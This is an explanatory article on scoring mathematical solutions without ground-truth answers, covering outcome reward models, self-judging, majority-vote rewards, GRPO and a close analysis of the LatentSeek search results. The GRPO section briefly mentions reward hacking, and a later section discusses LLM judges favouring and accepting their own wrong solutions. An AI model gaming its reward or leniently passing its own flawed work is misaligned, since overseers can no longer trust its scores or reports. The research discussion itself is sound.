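# Outcome reward models and self-rewarding in mathematical reasoning without ground-truth answers

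## How a solution can be scored when the answer is unknown

When a mathematical problem has an answer key, a program can score a language model's solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. Many problems have no key, because nobody has solved them or paid for the answers. A developer who wants to pick the best of several solutions to such a problem, or to train the model on its better attempts, needs another source of scores. One source is an outcome reward model, a separate model trained to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. The alternative is self-rewarding, in which the score comes from the model that wrote the solution. This score may be the model's own rating of the solution, the agreement among several of its attempts, or the probability it gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. In the 2025 LatentSeek experiment, self-scoring guided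 a search for solutions far better than an off-the-shelf reward model did.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs. The model that writes the solutions is the policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to solution $y$ for problem $x$. The known correct final answer, $a^*$, is the ground-truth answer. Checking a match takes some care, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for some datasets and, for mathematics, a program called Math-Verify that tests whether two expressions are equivalent. Gold-label training is reinforcement learning with the result of this check as the reward:

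$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gold-label training is the reference point for every method that works without labels.

Three sets of problems recur in the experiments. GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH-500 consists of 500 test problems chosen at random from MATH, a harder collection drawn from competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest of fifteen problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. All three have answer keys. Researchers studying scoring without answers hide the key from the method and use it afterwards to grade the results.

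### Scorers that learn from correctness or from preference

Trained scorers for mathematics go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), which also introduced GSM8K. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict the mark. For a new problem, they sampled another 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier rated highest. With 6-billion-parameter models, this did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The name "outcome-supervised reward model" came a year later in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), which compared these models with ones that score each step of the reasoning.

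An outcome reward model (ORM) takes in a problem and a solution and puts out a probability $p_\phi(x, y)$ that the final answer is correct. Its training data are solutions with a label $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\big[\,c \log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-c)\log\big(1 - p_\phi(x,y)\big)\big]$$

For a correct solution, the loss is about 0.11 if the model rates it 0.9 and about 2.3 if the model rates it 0.1. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the average loss. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the source of MATH-500, trains the ORM to predict the whole solution's label after every token and uses the prediction at the last token as the score. Cobbe and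 colleagues had found that a verifier of this kind overfits less than one that makes a single prediction per solution.

The labels are known to be flawed because some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the automatic check still marks them correct. An ORM therefore learns to predict whether the answer is right rather than whether the reasoning is sound.

A preference reward model learns from comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. If $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the standard loss, which Nathan Lambert derives in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is

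$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the loss. A preference score can rank two solutions to a problem, but it does not estimate the chance that either is correct. If both are wrong, one will usually still score higher, perhaps because it is tidier.

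Developers often use preference reward models as if they were ORMs, and the literature uses the term loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an in-between case, in which researchers apply the pairwise loss to pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Lambert classifies the result as a preference model because of its loss. For mathematics, the labels probably matter more than the loss, because such a model has at least been trained on correctness, while a model trained on chat preferences may have learned little about it.

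### Scores from the policy itself

In self-judging, the developer prompts the policy to assess its own solution. The idea reached wide notice through Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Starting from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, they had the model write four responses to each prompt and grade each response out of five. The best and worst became a preference pair for the next round of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions on which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent between the first and third versions. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. That is perhaps unsurprising, as the grading prompt awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none explicitly for a correct answer. For mathematics a narrower question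 is more natural:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = \pi_\theta(\text{“yes”} \mid x,\, y,\, \text{“Is this solution correct?”})$$

One can use this probability as the score or simply record a yes as 1 and a no as 0.

An agreement reward needs no judging prompt. It grew out of self-consistency, a method for choosing an answer at test time that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed: sample many solutions to a problem, ignore the reasoning, and take the most common final answer. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K went from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, with no additional training and no second model. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues turned the vote into a training reward. *TTVS* (2026), which builds on their method, writes it in two steps:

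$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

The second expression is the gold-label reward with the majority answer $\hat a$ in place of the true answer $a^*$. When the majority answer is correct, the two rewards are identical for every sample. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for most proofs.

A confidence reward looks at the probabilities the policy assigned while writing. The simplest version is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens:

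$$r_{\text{conf}}(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and the log-probability of the whole solution is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by the length keeps long solutions from scoring badly just because they are long. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several related rewards, including rewards for low entropy, which means that the policy concentrates its probability on few candidates for the next token. All of them rest on the assumption that confident solutions tend to be correct. Results from Wang and colleagues (2022) give reason for caution. When they weighted each vote by the solution's length-normalised probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1 percent, no better than with unweighted votes, because PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

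Like "ORM", the term "self-rewarding" has no settled meaning. Yuan and colleagues use it to mean self-judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the self-reward as the policy's log-probability for the whole response, under a heading about language models as judges, while He and colleagues distinguish general-purpose self-judging methods from the agreement and confidence rewards they study. In its broad sense, the term covers self-judging, agreement and confidence rewards, because the policy is the only source of the score in each.

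### What a score is for

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. The possible gain depends on how often at least one of the $N$ is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model across seven benchmarks. On average, a majority vote found the right answer for 66.2 percent of problems, and at least one sample was right for 74.7 percent, so a perfect scorer would have beaten the vote by only 8.5 points. With an imperfect scorer, accuracy can also fall as $N$ grows. With Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then declined, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier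 scores highly.

A score can also guide the policy while it is still writing a solution. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (2025) describes systems that use an ORM in beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions and drops the rest, and in tree search, which branches from promising steps.

In reinforcement learning the score changes the policy itself. Much of the work on mathematics uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy writes a group of $G$ solutions, and each solution gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each with the rest of its group:

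$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. An update makes every token of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and there is usually a penalty for drifting far from a reference model. The formula works with rewards from any source. DeepSeekMath used a trained reward model and 64 solutions per problem, but a vote or a yes-or-no verdict can supply the reward instead. Because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, scoring every solution too high by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. If all the solutions in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Training on an imperfect score can also lead to reward hacking, in which the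 score rises while correctness stalls or falls.

### Three senses of "no ground truth"

"Without ground truth" may mean that no answers were available for training the scorer, for training the policy, or at test time. A method can satisfy one of these conditions but not another.

Most ORMs were trained on problems with known answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the standard method, which is to sample solutions to these problems and label each one by comparing it with the known answer. This can take many problems; Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 with answers to train their step-by-step scorers. The trained ORM can then score solutions to other problems whose answers are unknown, but there is a risk of distribution shift, where those solutions differ in kind from the ones it was trained on.

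TTRL addresses the lack of answers for training the policy by running reinforcement learning on unlabelled test problems. An ORM can also supply the rewards there, in which case the policy trains without answers, although the ORM itself was trained with them. At test time, answers are normally missing whenever someone asks a model a real question, and both an ORM and a majority vote can be used without them.

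Self-rewarding can do without answers in all three senses for the task at hand, but the policy may have been trained on answers earlier. He et al. credit gold-label training for the mathematical strength of leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series. A majority vote among samples from such a model uses no answer key, but it draws on what the model learned from earlier keys. Yuan et al. also used outside data to train their judge, in this case 1,630 grading examples selected for agreement with human rankings.

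### Ten samples scored four ways

The scorers can disagree. Suppose a policy writes ten solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12. Four end in 12, five in 18 and one in 7.

Suppose an ORM rates the solutions ending in 12 at 0.90, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, those ending in 18 at 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and the one ending in 7 at 0.10. Suppose also that under self-judging the policy approves three of the four 12s and four of the five 18s but rejects the 7. The agreement reward gives 1 to each 18, because 18 has the most votes, and 0 to every other solution. The table shows the answer that best-of-10 would select under each scorer and the average GRPO advantage for the solutions behind each answer. A positive advantage means that training would make those solutions more likely on average.

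| Scorer | Answer selected | Advantage of 12 (correct) | Advantage of 18 | Advantage of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, for reference | 12 | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| ORM | 12 | +0.97 | −0.45 | −1.61 |
| Self-judging | tie; 18 with probability 4/7 | +0.11 | +0.22 | −1.53 |
| Agreement | 18 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

The ORM does well here because the example assumes its ratings are good. It scores each solution separately, so the number of solutions that answer 18 doesn't affect its scores. But best-of-10 keeps only the top-rated solution, so a single bad rating can change the result. If the ORM had rated the best-looking 18 at 0.95 instead of 0.60, best-of-10 would have selected that solution. The same error would have done less harm in training, because the 12s would still have had a positive advantage on average and the 18s a negative one.

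When the model judges its own solutions, seven tie for the top score, and a random pick among them is more likely to be wrong than right. Scoring each solution by the probability the model gives to "yes" would break the tie, though not necessarily in favour of 12. In training, nearly all of the effect is to make the lone answer of 7 less likely, and 18 is reinforced slightly more than 12.

Agreement does worst here, giving nine of the ten solutions the opposite of the reward they deserve. If just one of the 18s had been a 12, though, 12 would have won the vote five to four and all the rewards would have matched the answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win even when a policy is right only 30 percent of the time, if the wrong answers differ enough from one another. The four 12s would have won here if the six wrong answers had all been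 different, but five of them were 18.

A margin of one vote in ten may also be luck, since another ten samples from the same policy could reverse it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the vote's reliability as varying from prompt to prompt with the finite number of samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak, so it rewards the majority answer only when agreement passes a strict threshold. With a threshold of six votes in ten, for example, 18 would have earned no reward.

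## The LatentSeek experiment, a direct comparison at test time

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LatentSeek in *Seek in the Dark*. It searches for a better solution to one problem at a time without changing the model's weights. They ran the search with scores from four sources: the policy's own judgement, a separately trained reward model, the answer key, and a constant that carries no information. The policies and problems were the same for all four, but the comparison is not entirely clean, partly because of how the search uses a score.

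### How the search works

A language model produces each token in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. LatentSeek edits the hidden states. The search goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a chain of thought, meaning a solution with its reasoning spelled out, by taking the most probable token at every position. A scorer rates it.
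2. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the search stops and returns the solution.
3. Otherwise LatentSeek takes the hidden states behind the first part of the solution, typically 10 to 30 percent of its tokens, and shifts each one by a step of policy gradient, a standard way of adjusting a system so that its expected reward goes up.
4. The final layer turns each shifted hidden state into its most probable token. Together these tokens make a new opening.
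5. The policy continues from this opening to a complete solution, and the scorer rates that.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, up to ten times. If no solution has passed by then, the search returns the last one.

LatentSeek returns its latest solution rather than its best-scoring one, so it can write a correct solution, score it below the threshold, and then return a wrong one.

The shift in step 3 has a simple form. Let $z_t$ be the hidden state behind token $y_t$, $r$ the score, $\eta$ the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps), and $w_v$ the final layer's weight vector for token $v$. Then

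$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, r\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid z_t), \qquad \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid z_t) = w_{y_t} - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid z_t)\, w_v$$

The gradient points from the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors towards the vector of the token the policy has just written. The self-judging score and the answer-key score both lie between −1 and 0, and a negative score $r$ reverses the gradient, so each step pushes the hidden states away from whatever the policy has just written. A score of −1 pushes them further than a score of −0.3, but in the same direction. The difference in distance may be slight, because the settings for the AIME runs list Adam as the optimiser, and Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the effect of the score's size.

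So the score gives almost no information about what a better solution would look like. The search keeps altering the opening, and the score mainly determines when it ends. Li and colleagues plot the self-judging score rising over the iterations and take this as a sign that the updates lead the policy towards higher reward. But the average score could also rise if the openings changed blindly, since solutions that pass the threshold stay as they are while the others keep changing.

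### Four checks on one's own solution

To get a self-judging score, LatentSeek prompts the policy to run four true-or-false checks on its completed solution. The first is whether the final answer is correct, and the policy is told not to analyse the steps. The second is whether the solution interprets the problem correctly; one example in the prompt is a solution that multiplies a price by 1.15 where the problem said 1.5 times. For the third, the policy is told to extract every calculation and redo it. The fourth is whether the solution reaches a clear final answer, so "8" passes and an unevaluated formula fails. The final-answer and comprehension checks each have a weight of 1, the calculation and clear-answer checks each have a weight of 2, and the total is scaled to between −1 and 0.

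The check on whether the final answer is correct therefore has a sixth of the weight, while the check on whether the solution gives a clear answer, right or wrong, has a third. If the scaling is linear, a solution that fails only the final-answer check scores −1/6, or about −0.167. Li and colleagues counted scores above −0.2 as positive when they measured the accuracy of the self-judgements, so this solution would pass even though the policy judged its final answer to be wrong. A solution that fails only the calculation check would score −0.333 and count as negative.

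### Results by model

The comparison with the reward model covers five policies from 2024, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Most of the paper's experiments use two prompts. One asks the policy to put its final answer in a box, a common convention in mathematical typesetting. The other asks for the reasoning and the answer as separate fields in JSON, a structured format that programs can read easily. For the reward model Li and colleagues report only the JSON prompt, with these accuracies in percent:

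| Policy | Chain of thought | Search with reward model | Search with self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.20 | 61.18 | 80.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.31 | 28.28 | 44.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.41 | 66.64 | 85.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.81 | 91.05 | 92.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.07 | 76.80 | 83.70 |
| Average | 61.56 | 64.79 | 77.18 |

Self-judging outperforms the reward model for every policy, by 12.4 points on average. The margin is 19 points for Qwen2-7B and under 2 for Qwen2.5-14B, which had little room to improve. Search with the reward model raised accuracy by 3.23 points on average, but the results varied widely. It helped the smallest Qwen model and Llama, solved only three more problems with Qwen2.5-7B, and made the other two policies less accurate than they were without search. An earlier version of the paper includes a sixth policy, Mistral-7B, whose accuracy also fell, from 41.70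 to 37.00 percent.

The reward model looks even weaker when compared with a control that gave every solution the same score. With no information about any solution, the control search averaged 62.97 percent. The reward model added only 1.82 points, mostly on Llama. Changing the openings without regard to correctness was therefore enough to produce nearly half of the reward model's apparent gain over chain of thought.

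With the answer key as the scorer, the same search does far better. Li and colleagues call this the perfect sparse reward: 0 if the final answer matches the key and −1 if it does not. The current version of the paper averages these results over the two prompts, so they do not belong in the table above. On the same basis, averaged over both prompts and the five policies, the accuracies are:

| Problems | Chain of thought | Search with self-judging | Search with answer key |
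|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 53.1 | 57.6 | 75.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 13.0 |

The earlier version lists results for each prompt separately. With the JSON prompt alone, the answer-key search averages 89.0 percent on GSM8K, about 12 points above self-judging and 26 above the constant reward. On MATH-500, self-judging achieves a much smaller share of the answer-key search's gain, 4.5 of 22.4 points. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises a single policy's accuracy by 3.3 points.

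### Why stopping matters

The answer key gives the search no information about how to fix a wrong solution, because it scores every wrong answer −1, however close, and the search ends as soon as the answer is right. LatentSeek always takes the most probable token, so its search involves no chance, and a constant score of −1 with the same settings would produce exactly the same solutions until the first correct answer. The search with the key keeps that solution, while the search with the constant continues to push the hidden states away from it until the tenth revision, which may or may not be correct. The perfect score's only advantage over the constant is therefore that it stops the search at the first correct answer.

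This also changes what the answer-key results mean. They give the share of problems for which at least one solution along the way was correct, much like the share of problems with at least one correct sample in best-of-$N$. Li and colleagues extended the search by allowing Qwen2.5-1.5B up to 256 revisions with the answer key. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.8 to 82.8 percent, after 61.8 revisions on average, and they compare this with 85.5 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview. However, the small model's attempts were checked against the key to decide which to keep, while o1-preview had to answer without one. The result is good evidence that the search can reach correct solutions, but a user without the key could not pick them out.

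An imperfect scorer falls somewhere between the key and the constant, and a simplified model shows what determines where. Suppose each revision is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the scorer accepts correct solutions with probability $\alpha$ and wrong ones with probability $\beta$. Among accepted revisions, the odds of a correct answer are then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

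If 60 percent of revisions are correct and the scorer accepts correct ones three times as often as wrong ones ($\alpha = 3\beta$), the odds that an accepted solution is correct are 4.5, up from 1.5 before selection, so about 82 percent of accepted solutions are correct. With the answer key as scorer, $\beta$ is zero and every accepted solution is correct. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, selection does not raise the share of correct solutions.

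Revision can also lower accuracy, because the latent updates tend to garble the text and may leave a solution worse than the original chain of thought. If a policy's first solutions are correct 90 percent of the time and its revisions 60 percent of the time, a scorer that rejects a fifth of all solutions at random lowers accuracy to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84$ percent. Rejecting correct first answers is especially harmful for a strong policy, because most of its first answers are correct. This could explain why Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B lost accuracy under the reward model, although Li and colleagues do not report how often it rejected correct solutions.

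With self-judging, the model often accepted its first solution without any revision. On GSM8K with the JSON prompt, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.14 revisions per problem, so it accepted its first solution on at least 86 percent of the problems. Accepting nearly every first solution is safe for a model that is right on 92 percent of the problems, but not for a weaker one. Mistral-7B averaged 0.24 revisions, so it accepted at least 76 percent of its first solutions, although only 41.70 percent of them were correct. It therefore accepted a wrong first solution on at least a third of all the problems. The search raised Mistral's accuracy by less than three points, which the earlier version of the paper attributes to its limited ability as a judge.

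Li and colleagues report that self-judging is 82.68 percent accurate. A judge that approved everything would be right exactly as often as the solutions were. Across the five policies, it would score 61.56 percent on the original JSON solutions, 77.18 percent on the JSON solutions that the search returns, and 83.29 percent on those returned with the boxed prompt. An accuracy of 82.68 percent would therefore show real skill on the original JSON solutions but none on the returned boxed ones. The overall figure also doesn't separate accepted wrong answers from rejected right ones, which affect the search differently. Accepting a wrong answer leaves the policy's accuracy unchanged, whereas rejecting a right one puts a correct solution at risk.

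### The reward model and what it was asked to score

Li and colleagues conclude that existing outcome reward models are not effective enough for this use, and that better ones are needed where there are no ground-truth answers. They add that an outcome reward model would in principle be preferable to self-rewarding. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that one reward model, in one kind of search on grade-school problems, was barely more useful than a constant reward.

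It was probably not an outcome reward model in the strict sense either. The paper labels it a "Math Reward Model" and cites Skywork-Reward, a family of preference reward models that Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Neither version of the paper specifies which trained model it used. If it was one of those in the cited work, it was trained on preferences, not correctness labels, and the experiment has little bearing on verifiers like those of Cobbe and colleagues.

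A preference score also fits badly into this search. Because a preference model's training fixes only the differences between scores, a score of zero has no special meaning. But LatentSeek compares the score with an absolute threshold and uses its sign to set the direction of each step. If a solution gets a positive raw score below the threshold, the update makes the existing tokens more probable, and the opening will probably stay the same through all ten steps. The researchers may have rescaled the scores to avoid this, but they describe no rescaling. They also give no threshold or learning rate for the reward-model run, although they list detailed settings for the runs with self-judging and with the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B both ended within a point of where they started, which is consistent with either a search that hardly moved or scores that did not separate correct solutions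 from incorrect ones.

Tuning might account for some of the gap. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with the JSON prompt, the learning rate was 10 with self-judging and 0.03 with the answer key, more than a three-hundredfold difference. The researchers evidently chose settings for each run. If the reward model was run with settings chosen for another scorer, the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

Because LatentSeek picks each token of the opening separately, the tokens need not fit together. One solution by Llama begins "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and continues that way before arriving at the correct distance of 230 miles, which the ordinary chain of thought had got wrong. A preference model's training data will contain very little writing like this, and normally a fluent alternative will have been preferred to it. This is a distribution shift caused by the search, and the garbling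 may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. A reward model that penalises it would keep giving low scores to correct revisions, and the search would keep changing them.

Self-judging has some protection here. The policy reads the same garbled text, but the prompts direct it to the final answer, the arithmetic and whether there is a conclusion, and the final-answer prompt includes an instruction to ignore the steps. None of the four checks covers style. Another way to avoid the problem is to score the hidden states without first decoding them into words. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) explores this with Huginn-3.5B, a model that represents its intermediate reasoning as a sequence of hidden states, and reports that these states contain usable reward signals.

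### How much of the gain is formatting

The JSON prompt strongly affects the accuracy of some policies even before any search. Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 68.08 percent of the GSM8K problems when it has to box its answer, but only 15.31 percent when it has to write JSON. Because the problems are the same, a lack of arithmetic skill cannot explain the 53-point drop. The table shows the accuracy of plain chain of thought under each prompt and how many points search with self-judging added.

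| Policy | Boxed, before search | Gain | JSON, before search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68.01 | 16.37 | 65.20 | 15.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.08 | 2.81 | 15.31 | 28.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.86 | 1.28 | 66.41 | 18.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.03 | 0.46 | 91.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.19 | 28.35 | 69.07 | 14.63 |

Every policy except Qwen2-7B gained more from the search with the prompt that gave it the lower starting accuracy. This is partly expected, because a lower start leaves more room to improve. But Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both score lower after searching with the JSON prompt than they do with the boxed-answer prompt and no search. Even when the search uses the answer key, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, reaches only 67.48 percent with the JSON prompt, just below its 68.08 percent with the boxed-answer prompt and no search. For these two models, most of the gain from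 searching with the JSON prompt may have come from working around the format.

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this. Its JSON solutions were 3.8 times as long after the search as before, while every other policy's solutions stayed within about 10 percent of their original length, so the model had probably been cutting its reasoning short to fit the format. At a learning rate of 10, one step can plausibly replace the whole opening, including whatever was keeping the solution short. The position of the change also matters. When Li and colleagues left the opening intact and altered hidden states starting 40 percent of the way into the solution, this model reached only 22.44 percent, about half of what it reached with a new opening.

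Llama has trouble with the box instead, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt is an alternative to the search that takes little compute. The earlier version of the paper quotes 83.4 percent on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B prompted this way, a number taken from other researchers' work. LatentSeek's best result for the model without the answer key is 83.7 percent. Worked examples show a model how to lay out an answer as well as how to reason, so the similar scores again suggest that some of the search's benefit comes from better presentation.

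Qwen3-4B, a newer policy, shows the same pattern on the harder problems of AIME 2024. It solved 63.3 percent with the boxed prompt and 40.0 percent with the JSON prompt, and search with self-judging raised these to 73.3 and 56.7 percent. The gain with the boxed prompt does not come from recovering from the JSON format, but it amounts to only three problems.

The two scorers are not equally suited to repairing a format, and this affects the comparison between them. A third of the self-judging score depends on a clear final answer, so a malformed or unfinished solution fails by design and the search continues. A preference model may well give a good score to a tidy but truncated JSON object. Without Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two policies that the JSON prompt hurt most, self-judging's average lead over the reward model shrinks from 12.4 to 9.2 points. Most of the remaining lead comes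 from Qwen2-7B, which gained about as much with the boxed format as with JSON, so formatting is a poor explanation of why self-judging worked, at least for that model.

Li and colleagues ran best-of-$N$ only with self-judging. Running it with the reward model as well could have shown whether that model is a poor scorer or just a poor match for the latent search, since best-of-$N$ scores ordinary sampled text and needs no threshold. With ten samples and the JSON prompt, best-of-$N$ with self-judging averaged 81.5 percent on GSM8K for the four larger policies, against 85.4 for LatentSeek with self-judging and 73.9 for LatentSeek with the reward model. Self-judging thus retains most of its value outside the latent search. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, best-of-10 gave 7.73 percent, half the model's accuracy with a single chain of thought. Its accuracy rose to 44.20 percent in LatentSeek with self-judging,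 but the best-of-10 result makes it doubtful that the small model's skill as a judge produced that rise.

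## How often each scorer is right

The results of the LatentSeek comparison depended on both the quality of the scores and how the search worked. To test a scorer alone, researchers have it judge finished solutions without seeing the correct answers, then check its verdicts against those answers.

### Accuracy, base rates and the vote

A scorer that accepts or rejects solutions can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate $f_a$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, and the false rejection rate $f_r$ is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Accuracy combines them in proportions that depend on the policy. If $p$ is the base rate, meaning the share of solutions that are correct, then

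$$\text{accuracy} = p\,(1-f_r) + (1-p)(1-f_a)$$

Suppose a policy solves 900 of 1,000 problems correctly. One judge approves every solution, and another misjudges 10% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Approves everything | Wrong on a tenth of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
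| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 90% | 98.8% |

A judge that approves every solution is 90 percent accurate when 90 percent of the solutions are correct, but its verdicts don't help tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The 82.68 percent accuracy reported for LatentSeek's self-judging is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many of the solutions were correct.

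*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the base rate with "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the policy's own accuracy. In the example, it is 0 for the judge that approves everything and 8.8 points for the other. Verifier gain estimates how much the policy's accuracy would rise if it kept writing solutions until the judge accepted one. In tests on 144 pairings of policy and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem, the predicted gains tracked the real ones well.

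Best-of-$N$ selection is the usual test for scorers that give a number rather than a verdict. The right baseline is the majority vote over the same $N$ samples, because the vote needs no extra model calls. A scorer can easily do better than a single sample but worse than the vote.

### Models that judge their own work when asked

Early results on self-judging were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that prompting a model to review and revise its reasoning did not make it more accurate. *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2025) found the same for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Prompting it to revise its MATH-500 solutions lowered its accuracy from 65.4 to 51.4 percent, because it changed 15.4 percent of its answers from right to wrong and only 1.4 percent from wrong to right. When the answer key determined which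 solutions it should revise, it no longer made any right answers wrong, but it still fixed only 1.4 percent, so it was bad at revising as well as at knowing when to revise.

Since then, many models have learned to check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73 percent from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1 to 2 percent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that this is why a separate round of self-judging still helps the older models but adds almost nothing for the newer ones. A keyword count is a crude measure, but the explanation is plausible because a solution that has already passed the model's own checks will probably pass another.

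Across 37 models and nine tasks, Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging themselves and most from a judge in a different model family. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The judges were all prompted general-purpose models, so the study does not cover trained ORMs, but it gives some reason to expect that a separate scorer can catch errors that the policy misses.

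*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own output to a much weaker model's may be right, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used answer keys to separate the two in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They had 11 models compare their own solutions with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders, and examined the pairs in which exactly one solution was correct.

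On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution in such a pair, it was right 96.57 percent of the time. When its own solution was wrong, it still preferred it 86 percent of the time. Both figures are possible because its own solution was rarely wrong. Suppose its solution is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and it always prefers it in those pairs. Even if it also prefers its own solution in 86 percent of the other four, it is right in about 96.5 percent of the pairs where it prefers its own. The second figure matters more for finding errors, and it tended to be higher for stronger models.

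It is less clear that favouritism is the cause. A model that misinterprets a problem when solving it will probably misinterpret it again when judging, whoever wrote the solution. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when those models came from other families. This fits shared mistakes at least as well as it fits a preference for one's own writing. Chen and colleagues also found that the bias shrank when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

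### Teaching a policy to judge itself

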